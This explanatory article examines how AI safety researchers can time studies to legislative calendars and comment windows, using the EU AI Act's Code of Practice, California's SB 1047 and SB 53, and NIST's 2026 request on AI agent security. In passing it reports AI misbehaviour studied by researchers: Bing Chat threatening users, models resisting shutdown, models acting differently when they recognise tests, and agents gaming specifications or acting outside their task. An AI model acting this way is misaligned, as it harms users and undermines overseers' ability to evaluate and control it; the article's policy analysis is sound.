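# Timing AI safety research to legislative calendars and regulatory comment windows

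## How AI rules get their dates, and where research can enter

Governments write rules on artificial intelligence (AI) to deadlines. A bill usually lapses if the legislature adjourns before voting on it, an agency accepts comments until a published date, and a regulator needs to finish its guidance before the duties it explains take effect. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and their tests, experiments and surveys could inform these rules. Their findings can change a rule only while its text can still be revised, so timing research to legislative calendars means working out when that period ends and having results ready before then.

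A case from the European Union shows how much longer a study can take than a comment window allows. On 14 November 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that provide such models can use the voluntary Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission allowed two weeks for comments, until 28 November (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts on which safety measures would work, is also dated 14 November and argues that research of this kind should inform the Code. The survey team held a preparatory workshop on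 14 June, with a list of candidate measures already in hand, so the study took at least five months. A team that began the same survey on the day the draft appeared, and worked just as fast, would have finished in mid-April 2025. The last of four drafting rounds was due to end that month, according to a Commission notice, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

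The two weeks in this example are a comment window (or consultation), the set period in which an official body accepts written input on a question or a draft. The five months are lead time, the time from deciding to do a study to having a result that others can read and cite. Journal review can add many more months, so researchers short of time often release a preprint, a paper made public before peer review.

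Neither figure is enough without the effective deadline, the last date on which a finding can still alter the text. This often differs from the printed closing date. Drafters may settle a document's structure before comments close, and then a study that arrives on the final day meets the formal deadline but is too late in practice. The effective deadline can also come later than the printed one. Three more drafting rounds of the Code were to follow the 28 November closing date, so a finding that missed it could still reach a later draft. All these dates fall within a less clearly defined policy window, a period in which a government is able and willing to make or change a decision. Nobody publishes the opening and closing dates of these windows, and most theories about them are attempts to explain when they occur.

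### Why windows open

The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains the model and forty years of amendments to it. Kingdon described three streams that run side by side through a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue gets its chance during the brief periods when the three streams meet.

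Suppose experiments suggest that an AI model could help an untrained person produce a pathogen. That finding belongs to the problem stream. A scheme for outside audits of models before release belongs to the policy stream, as does any study of whether such audits catch what they should. A newly elected majority that wants to act on technology belongs to the politics stream. Researchers can contribute to the first two streams but can do very little about the third, so a sound study may go unused for years and then suddenly find readers. Proposals also have to exist before officials turn to a problem, because officials rarely have time to develop one from nothing, and their attention may well move on before it is ready.

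Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, who bring the streams together by attaching a ready solution to a current problem. Signé notes that some, such as lobbyists and advocates, are visible, while analysts and academics do similar work out of sight.

Critics said the model showed how issues reach the agenda but did little to explain why so many of them then fail. In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues responded by splitting the window in two. As Signé summarises their version, an agenda window opens when a problem meets a possible solution, and it produces a proposal. In the decision window that follows, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal, and vetoes and party numbers matter. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the agenda window usually produces a commitment to act, with the proposal still unfinished. If Øvald is right, much of a rule's content remains open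 after public attention fades, and a researcher who missed the first window can still contribute.

A crisis does not guarantee a window either. Signé cites Birkland's finding that the effect of a disaster or accident depends on whether the public already cared about the field, how clear the causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to use the moment. In a 2024 study that Signé also reviews, Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media preceded attention in the US Congress when it was about economics, but had no such influence when it was about ethics. Before treating rising public concern as a sign that legislators are about to act, a researcher should check what the concern is about.

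### Scheduled and unscheduled windows

Kingdon's most useful observation for planning is that windows differ in how far ahead people can predict them. Some open because a law comes up for renewal or a budget falls due. Others open because of an airliner crash or an unexpected election result.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted Kingdon's examples into four types of window. Routine windows follow from fixed procedures. Discretionary windows depend on what individual politicians choose to raise. Spillover windows occur when a related issue is drawn into a window that is already open, and random windows follow from crises and accidents. To test the scheme, he counted how often Canadian federal parliamentarians mentioned six issues, including acid rain, capital punishment and the constitution, between 1977 and 1992. He compared those counts with newspaper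 coverage, crime and unemployment rates, elections, budgets and the speeches from the throne that open a parliamentary session.

Mentions of all six issues rose and fell in regular cycles rather than at random. Mentions of all six also correlated with throne speeches, and mentions of five correlated with budgets. Capital punishment was the only issue on which newspaper coverage clearly ran ahead of Parliament, by two months. Howlett concluded that the most institutionalised windows are also the most frequent, and that people who want to influence policy should plan around them.

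That conclusion deserves some caution because most of the correlations with scheduled events were weak, between about 0.1 and 0.27, and Howlett himself warned that six cases are few. He counted talk in Parliament rather than changes in the law, and some of the cycles may reflect little more than the months in which Parliament sits. His method looks for regular cycles over fifteen years, so it is also poorly suited to detecting a single shock. His evidence supports the claim that much of a government's attention follows its own calendar, but it does not show that unscheduled windows matter less when they occur.

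OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened an important window for AI policy. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) recounts how organisations worried about the most advanced models put two years of work into it. Leicht thinks the window was too small for what they attempted. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill aimed at developers of the most capable models, which failed in 2024 and left an organised opposition behind. Part of his explanation is timing. The window opened before the most harmful capabilities had appeared, so advocates had to argue from forecasts. When studies at the time pointed to limited biological risk from existing models, advocates who had relied on that danger lost credibility. Leicht would have used the window to build government institutes with technical expertise, ready for the next one. He also grants that his argument weakens if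 dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, without a warning that could open a better window later. The first window had also not closed as firmly as he feared, since California enacted SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers, in September 2025.

Scheduled and unscheduled windows also affect each other, and an event nobody could have scheduled can lead to fixed deadlines. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers added one during negotiations that continued after the release of ChatGPT, which fits Howlett's spillover type fairly well. The finished Act then set a deadline of May 2025 for a Code of Practice and applied duties for general-purpose models from August 2025.

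### Who holds the pen at each stage

Scholars usually divide the life of a rule, from its origins to its revision years later, into stages. In practice, the stages do not always follow in order. *A New Recipe for Mixing Stages, Cycles, Soups and Streams* traces how theorists moved from describing the process as a straight line to describing it as a cycle, because most policies do not simply begin and end. The stages are still useful to a researcher because the person who can change the rule's wording differs at each one.

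| Stage | EU legislation | US federal agency | US state legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | The Commission, often at the request of governments or Parliament | Congress, the president or the agency's own leaders | Individual legislators |
| Drafting | Commission staff | Agency staff | The bill's sponsor, with the legislature's lawyers |
| Consultation | Commission staff | Agency staff | Committee members and their staff |
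| Negotiation | Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part | Agency leaders and, for major rules, White House reviewers | The sponsor, committees and party leaders |
| Adoption | Parliament and the Council | The head of the agency | The chambers by vote, then the governor |
| Implementation | The Commission and national authorities | Agency staff | The state agency or attorney general that the law names |
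| Review | The Commission, then Parliament and the Council if the law needs changing | The agency, or Congress | Legislators, through a new bill |

Signé describes a model by Howlett and colleagues in which many people take part in agenda setting, only those with formal authority take part in the decision, and participation widens again at implementation. Outside evidence is therefore easiest to introduce during agenda setting and implementation.

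Much of this is visible in advance in the early stages of EU lawmaking. The Commission has the right of initiative, the power to plan and propose new European laws, and every autumn it sets its priorities for the coming year in a work programme, according to the European Commission's *Tracking law-making*. It can add proposals for urgent and unexpected needs. Before proposing a new law or reviewing an old one, it issues a call for evidence, a short description of the initiative on which anyone may comment. In its consultation guidance, the European Commission (2023) tells staff to keep a standalone call open for four weeks and a full public consultation open for twelve. Run back to back, the two last sixteen weeks, well short of the five months that the expert survey took. These periods may also change. In January 2026, the Commission asked for views on how to reconcile evidence-based policymaking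 with the need for urgent action, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Call for Evidence on the Communication on Better Regulation* (2026).

Unusually for the EU, independent experts wrote the Code of Practice. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, organised the process and appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs. A researcher with a finding about risk assessment, for example, had to persuade a working-group chair rather than a Commission official.

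US agencies often start with a request for information (RFI), a notice asking the public for facts and views before they draft anything. A study submitted at this stage can affect which questions the eventual document covers, while one submitted in response to a finished draft is more likely to change a number or a definition. For binding rules, US law generally requires an agency to publish its proposal, take comments and answer the significant ones, which gives well-documented evidence some force. Agencies have no such general duty for voluntary guidance, which is mostly what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces. NIST is a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models and works with companies on how to evaluate them. The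 closest British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models and advises ministers but cannot make rules.

State legislatures have fewer formal comment windows. Evidence reaches a bill through the sponsor's office, letters to a committee or testimony at a hearing, and the dates that matter are the legislature's deadlines for introducing bills, voting in committee and amending on the floor. After the final vote the text is fixed, and the governor can generally only sign or veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, about a month after the legislature passed it. A new study published during that month could have influenced his decision but could not have changed the bill's text.

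EU adoption narrows the choice in much the same way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool. Anyone who wanted different wording had to reach the chairs before they delivered the Code.

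A rule's text can change again once it is in force. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of individual calculations. That number is written into the law, but the Commission can amend it by delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council can still object. Draft acts are usually open for feedback for four weeks, according to the European Commission's *Have your say on Commission initiatives*, so a study of whether training computation predicts dangerous capabilities would need to be largely complete before the draft appears.

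Many laws and codes also contain a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine them by a set date or at set intervals. Such reviews are the clearest example of Kingdon's scheduled window, because researchers can know the date years in advance, early enough to finish almost any study.

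## Why evidence that arrives late often goes unused

A sound study can fail to affect a rule simply because it appeared after the people writing the rule stopped considering new evidence, which they do for legal, political and staffing reasons. Evidence about AI can also go out of date before anyone reads it.

### How a text closes

The firmest barrier to late evidence is the official record behind a binding US federal rule. The record contains the agency's proposal, the comments and the studies the agency considered, and a court hearing a challenge normally judges the rule on that record alone. Once comments close, agency staff have good reason to stop adding to it. If they rely heavily on a late study, they may have to invite comments on it, which takes months, but a challenger can rarely fault them for leaving it out.

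The US Supreme Court defended this kind of closure in Vermont Yankee (1978), a case about nuclear power licences. Opponents of a plant in Michigan had asked the regulator to reopen a licensing proceeding because new federal guidance called for attention to energy conservation. The Court upheld the regulator's refusal, repeating an older warning that agencies would never finish anything if each new fact entitled the parties to a rehearing. NIST also sets closing dates for comments, but its guidance is voluntary, so it has more freedom to consider late evidence and seldom has to defend a record in court.

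Legislators reach a deal by trading one clause against another, so anyone who asks to change a number afterwards invites the other side to ask for something back. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Nine months later, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, complained that there was "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in the Act and in a US executive order. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, whose results suggested that developers could also gain capability through inference scaling, or letting a trained model use more computation on each problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that this may weaken rules that count only training computation. Both points emerged after negotiators had settled the threshold,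 so the main way left to use them is a delegated act.

Officials may have the power to reopen a settled point and still decline to use it. Reopening gives those who lost the earlier debate a second chance, and it obliges a minister or sponsor to explain what was wrong with a text they recently defended. This cause is harder to document than the others because officials who leave a text alone rarely have to record why, so the case for it rests more on what politicians stand to lose than on recorded examples.

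The people working on a policy also change. The outside experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice finished that work when they delivered the text. A researcher who had spent months explaining a method to one of them would then have had to find the person responsible for the subject at the Commission and start again.

The remaining cause is that AI companies replace the models researchers have studied. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, was partly out of date before it was published. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added an update on o3 and warned that AI had gained capabilities since the writing team finished its risk assessments. Early studies also found limited biological risk from the models that existed then. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra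 safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

Reassuring findings probably lose more value from delay than alarming ones do. If one model can help with a dangerous task, its more capable successors probably can too, at least until someone adds a safeguard. But a regulator can infer little about the next model from a finding that the current one cannot help.

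### What studies of research use found

Lateness is one of many things that keep research out of policy. To find out which are most often reported, Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, searched eleven databases for work published between July 2000 and September 2012. From 6,879 records they kept 145 studies, carried out in more than 59 countries. They recorded the factors each study reported as hindering the use of evidence, helping it, or both.

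| Factor | Studies reporting it as a barrier | Studies reporting it as a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing or opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Staff turnover or continuity | 9 | 3 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

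Poor timing is the third most commonly reported barrier, appearing in 29% of the studies. The earlier review that Oliver and her colleagues set out to update, which covered 24 health-policy studies, also found that poor timing was a main barrier. Staff turnover is reported far less often, perhaps only because few interviewers asked about it.

The review shows that people often blame timing, but it cannot show how many decisions would have gone differently if the research had come sooner. Its "timing or opportunity" category covers both studies that came out after the decision and officials who had no time to read earlier ones, and only the first is a problem of late research. Most of the 145 studies relied on interviews or surveys, and 109 reported people's perceptions, while only 11 reported observations of how officials used evidence. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that they counted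 how often each factor came up without weighting it or judging the quality of the studies. Researchers or people with academic posts wrote 137 of the study reports, and policymakers were co-authors on three. Researchers may find it more comfortable to believe that a paper came too late than that it was no use, and officials may find lateness the politer explanation to give.

Most of the evidence also comes from health policy. Some of it should carry over to AI, since a legislator's adviser needs clear findings and someone to call, whatever the subject. The review found much the same barriers in very different countries and policy fields, but cautioned that this might be because the studies used similar methods.

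Lateness probably does more harm in AI than in health. Health authorities make many decisions repeatedly, such as which medicines to fund or which treatments to recommend, so a trial that misses one round can inform the next. A legislature may pass only one law on frontier AI in several years. The AI model in an experiment may also have been replaced before the results are out, whereas a drug stays the same. The access problem also differs, because health officials in these studies often struggled to find or obtain published research, while AI developers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, keep much of the relevant information about training data, internal tests and safety problems to themselves.

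*Barriers and facilitators to uptake of systematic reviews by policy makers*, a scoping review of health research, lists a shortage of work on emerging technologies among the barriers, so officials may have no study to wait for. In *Use of health systems evidence by policymakers in Eastern Mediterranean countries*, a survey, overriding political forces accounted for 49 of the 446 barriers (11%) that respondents named. More respondents named a lack of funding or of policy-relevant research. The political share might well be higher for frontier AI bills, which attract far more organised lobbying than most health-service decisions.

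### Influence that takes years

A study that arrives too late to inform a decision may still matter later. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who began studying governments' use of research in the 1970s, thought research rarely caused a particular law to pass. In a 1977 article, quoted by Carrie Conaway in an essay for educators, she argued that officials use research mainly to "orient themselves to problems". Weiss called this the enlightenment function of research. Conaway thinks it is probably far more common than the use educators usually imagine, in which a policymaker reads a report and acts on it. A National Academies review of studies of US federal decision makers makes a similar distinction between conceptual use, in which research gives officials a general understanding, and instrumental use, in which they apply it to a specific decision.

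Weiss carried out six empirical studies of how research is used, starting with a survey of mental health policymakers, administrators and researchers, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a class she addressed. Her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarized on AcaWiki, includes a tactical use, in which an agency points to research to deflect criticism. An official can cite a study under way as a reason not to act yet, whatever the study eventually finds.

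California offers a partial example of delayed influence in AI. Bommasani and colleagues published their article on 24 September 2024, when SB 1047 was already awaiting the governor's decision and its text was fixed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill days later and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, one of the article's authors, co-led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which made a similar case for evidence-based policy and called for mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence". SB 53 became law three months later. The argument outlived the bill that prompted it, but it had help from an author who was advising the governor. That fits the prominence of collaboration in Oliver's table better than the idea of a forgotten paper slowly changing minds.

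Weiss's view is also hard to test. She wrote that some contributions of research may "not be visible to the naked eye", according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, and an influence that nobody can see looks the same as none. Her view should be little comfort to a researcher who misses a deadline, unless the finding will stay relevant. The share of dangerous questions that one particular model answered in 2024 probably will not matter to someone drafting a testing requirement in three years, but evidence that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and can behave differently in each, will still matter.

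### Whether governments should wait

Governments could delay a decision until the evidence arrives, but this runs into what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may leave the public exposed, and a sudden jump in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench measures that do not work. This makes the dilemma worse, because the obstacles that keep late evidence out of a text also make its mistakes hard to correct.

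*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to ease the dilemma by sorting risks. It argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe. But it would defer risks that depend on capabilities nobody can yet foresee, because people can design protections more easily once they know how a capability will arise. This approach assumes that AI progress will not usually come in large jumps. If it does, a deferred risk could arrive without the warning the plan relies on.

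*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares acting early with acting late. An extra safeguard often costs a fairly predictable amount, while a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure can spread quickly to other systems. Regulators should therefore sometimes amend safety standards on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for a full study. That would help researchers facing a deadline. The case for acting early is less clear when a hasty rule also does lasting damage, for example by driving out small developers or requiring a test that measures the wrong thing.

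Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on the danger of acting too soon. They argue that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard", since major legislation may do more harm than good if its target is poorly understood. They want that evidence to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint, agreed in advance, that matches possible findings to policy responses, so that people who expect different findings can still agree on how to respond to each.

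Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce that evidence. They also think the existing evidence is lopsided. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that other researchers could learn from. Harms that are hard to measure get less study than those that are easy to measure, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

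Casper and his co-authors argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly asked for more research in order to delay it. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Their paper prints both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invites readers to guess which is which.

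The resemblance to tobacco is uncomfortable, but it proves less than Casper and colleagues suggest. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing it. In 2024 the evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties was much thinner, and someone could honestly say so. Casper and colleagues also choose cases in which the warnings proved right and leave out those in which a feared harm never appeared and waiting was sensible. AI companies do not behave quite like tobacco companies, either. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, a commentary that broadly accepts the parallel, notes that some leading figures in the industry publicise the risks of their own products, perhaps to gain more influence over how they are regulated.

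Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Without process rules, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer can use an internal warning against them in court.

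"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would have to document each model's basic specifications, their own and independent risk assessments, and their plans for reducing risk. They would also document how they monitor each model after release, how they secure it, how much computing power they use and how they could shut it down. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare developers' practices. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and have serious incidents reported. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine goals and partly met five, while the United States fully met only one, having a government institute.

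The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favour transparency requirements, a possible register of capable models and the reporting of harmful events. Casper and colleagues criticise these recommendations mainly as vague, and object that five of the seventeen authors had company affiliations the article did not disclose. A general notice about unlisted affiliations followed in October 2024. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully but don't make its argument wrong.

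Bommasani and colleagues differ from Casper and colleagues mainly over weak compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues respond to the lack of evidence behind the number by asking for more rigorous study. Casper and colleagues would tolerate a badly placed threshold if it only triggers registration, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration, but it is less convincing for independent risk assessments or security documentation, which could be expensive for a smaller company. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, but that does not help a company that has made no such promise.

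Bommasani and colleagues do not say how much evidence would meet the high evidentiary standard or who would decide, so an opponent of any bill can claim that the standard has not been met. SB 1047 would have both barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required audits and incident reports. In his veto message, Newsom demanded an approach based on empirical evidence, and his veto blocked the reporting duties along with the ban.

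Opinion has since moved towards rules that generate evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, calls for policymakers to set up reporting systems of this kind. It is still unclear whether the reports will be good enough to settle arguments. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that such rules were too recent to know how useful they would be in practice. Officials will also need the time and expertise to read what companies send them.

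## Working out when evidence is really needed

To find an effective deadline, a researcher starts from the date on which an official text has to be finished and works backwards. That date may come from a statute, an executive order or a legislature's calendar. The researcher then needs to know who writes the text and who has to approve it. US officials call the approval stage clearance. It can involve an agency's lawyers, its political leaders and other departments, and drafters rarely make large changes once it begins. The calculation is:

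effective deadline = date the text must be final − clearance time − drafting time

latest start for a study = effective deadline − lead time

This is the deadline for a finding that would change what a document covers or how it is organised, because officials make those choices when they begin to write. A finding that would correct a number or add an example can arrive while they are still drafting, so its deadline only has to allow for clearance time.

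The White House's AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities for AI, left little time for new research. President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and gave his advisers 180 days to write it, which made it due on 22 July (Mintz, 2025). If drafting took six weeks and clearance took four (both figures are guesses), a finding that would add a topic to the plan had to arrive by 13 May, when drafting would begin, and one that would correct a figure by 24 June, when clearance would begin. A study as long as the five-month expert survey described earlier would have had to start in mid-December 2024, before Trump took office. To meet the formal comment deadline of 15 March 2025, it would have had to start in mid-October 2024, before the election.

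Outsiders seldom know how long drafting and clearance will take. The simplest way to find out is to ask, since US notices usually name an official who answers questions. A researcher can also look up the agency's last few documents of the same kind and count the weeks between the close of comments and publication. Either method gives a range, and planning for the early end is safer.

### Signals that a window is coming

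The calculation is only useful to someone who learns of the formal date early enough. Due dates in laws and executive orders are the best signal because anyone can read them on the day of signing. The US government also publishes the Unified Agenda twice a year, which lists the regulations each agency plans to issue and their target dates. Agencies often miss those dates, and the list mostly leaves out voluntary guidance like NIST's.

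For voluntary guidance, the agency's own earlier documents are more informative. On 30 January 2026 NIST released a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said it also expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about uplift, the improvement in people's performance from access to an AI model. CAISI had not named uplift in January, but it was an obvious candidate, and a team that guessed correctly had almost ten months to prepare.

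A plan can also lead to a series of later windows. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to work on how organisations should respond to AI incidents, and NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and write a separate set of voluntary principles for cases in which highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training or testing. Someone who studies such behaviour can start gathering evidence well before NIST opens a comment window.

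Other signals come too late to start a study but soon enough to prepare a response. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, posts notices for public inspection shortly before publishing them. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported on NIST's request about AI agents from one of these early copies. Researchers who waited for NIST's own announcement learned of the request on 12 January, four days after the comment window opened.

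An alert set for "artificial intelligence" could miss the next notice, because NIST's recent drafts refer to "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### NIST's request about AI agents

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it use tools and take actions, sometimes with little human supervision. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January 2026 and set a 60-day comment period ending at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 9 March. NIST warned that later submissions "may not be considered", so staff could consider a late study but did not have to.

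If a team needs two weeks to write its response and another week for co-authors and employers to approve it, the 60-day window leaves 39 days for research, and the results must be ready by 16 February. That is enough time to reanalyse existing data or repeat a small experiment, but probably too little for anything that involves recruiting participants. The request therefore favoured people who already had findings. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation concerned with large-scale technological risks, cited Palisade Research's already public work on AI models that resist being shut down.

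NIST asked respondents who relied on research that was not widely published to attach copies, so a preprint or an internal dataset could count as evidence. NIST posts all comments online without redaction, so a team that attaches unpublished data also makes it public.

The notice contained 24 lettered questions under five headings, and NIST named nine of them as priorities for respondents with limited time. The table groups those nine by subject. The studies in the last column are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

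| Priority questions | Subject | A study that would help to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), 1(d) | Threats that are specific to agents, and how they change over time | The same attacks run against several generations of agents |
| 2(a), 2(e) | Security controls, their maturity, and which existing guidelines apply | A measurement of how far a control reduces successful attacks |
| 3(a), 3(b) | Ways to find threats and to assess a particular system | A comparison of test results with incidents after release |
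| 4(a), 4(b), 4(d) | Limiting an agent's access, reversing its actions and monitoring it | A trial of whether operators notice and undo harmful actions in time |

NIST asked several times how mature a method was in research and in practice. A researcher who demonstrated a new attack would have answered question 1(a), but officials who must recommend controls also need to know which defences work and whether anyone uses them. None of the nine priorities came from the fifth heading, which covered topics such as future research and other countries' approaches, so an essay on what researchers should study next was welcome but a lower priority.

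NIST did not want general material on chatbots or on people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks, so a trial of how much an agent helps novice hackers would have been out of scope. It did ask about models that cause security problems without any attacker, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives or by specification gaming (meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way its designers did not intend). AI safety researchers might easily have skipped the notice because it was about security, and so missed a question on their own subject.

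The Future of Life Institute organized its response by NIST's numbered topics and gave precedence to the priority questions. NIST had asked all respondents to specify which questions they were answering, which makes submissions easier for staff to sort and compare.

### What the agency received, and what it did next

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The roles commenters proposed for government included guiding implementation, helping with information sharing and promoting standards.

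Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), an outside digest of the same responses, puts more emphasis on keeping NIST's existing frameworks. It reports that the most common position was that NIST should extend those frameworks and avoid creating a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, all took this position. The two accounts are compatible, since a commenter can want new material on agents added to an existing framework. Together they suggest that NIST could most easily use a research finding that fits a document it already maintains, such as its catalogue of security controls.

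The date of the official summary is slightly unclear. NIST's citation record for Riggs and colleagues gives 18 May 2026, ten weeks after comments closed, but the report's web page also shows an update on 28 April, seven weeks after they closed. Either gap is a rough guide to how quickly CAISI staff can read and summarise a set of responses, but not to when they will finish the guidance itself. In its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST promised only that the input would inform future voluntary guidelines and its own research, and gave no date.

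Some of that future work was under way before the window closed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reported a new programme of standards and research on agents. It also mentioned a NIST concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. A team that missed the 9 March deadline by a week could still have commented on that paper if its findings concerned identity or access.

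In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft is the closest thing so far to a product of the request, but the connection is weak. NIST had already published a 2025 edition of the taxonomy, which it cited in the January notice, so it may well have released a new edition anyway. Its bulletin about the draft credited a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, and did not mention the responses to the request. This is mildly encouraging for a researcher who missed the March deadline, because a published paper could still reach the drafters through the literature review several months later.

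The names on these documents also help show who drafts. Peter Cihon was the contact for the January notice and co-wrote the summary. Maia Hamin, who also co-wrote the summary, is the named author of the November taxonomy, Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At least one person who had worked through the responses was therefore drafting the next text, and anyone with a late finding could have identified her colleagues in May.

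### Input before drafting and comments on a draft

NIST had no draft text to defend when it asked about agents. The benchmark draft it released the same month already had three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST's questions about that draft were correspondingly narrower. It asked which practices were missing, which were established and which were only emerging, whether anything was incorrect or unclear, and which terms to define. Commenters could email a marked-up copy, which suits a researcher who can propose replacement wording for a particular paragraph. NIST also asked a broader question about when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test would have been relevant to that question.

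Princeton University researchers drew on their recent work on the reliability of AI agents for their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), dated 31 March, the closing day. They probably could not have done that work within the 60-day comment window, but they had time to explain how it applied to the draft.

A team may get more than one chance to comment on a draft. NIST has issued a second public draft of its guidelines on managing misuse of powerful models, so a team can sometimes raise a problem in the first round and supply the data in the next. This is risky, though, because NIST may go straight to a final version or leave the draft unfinished.

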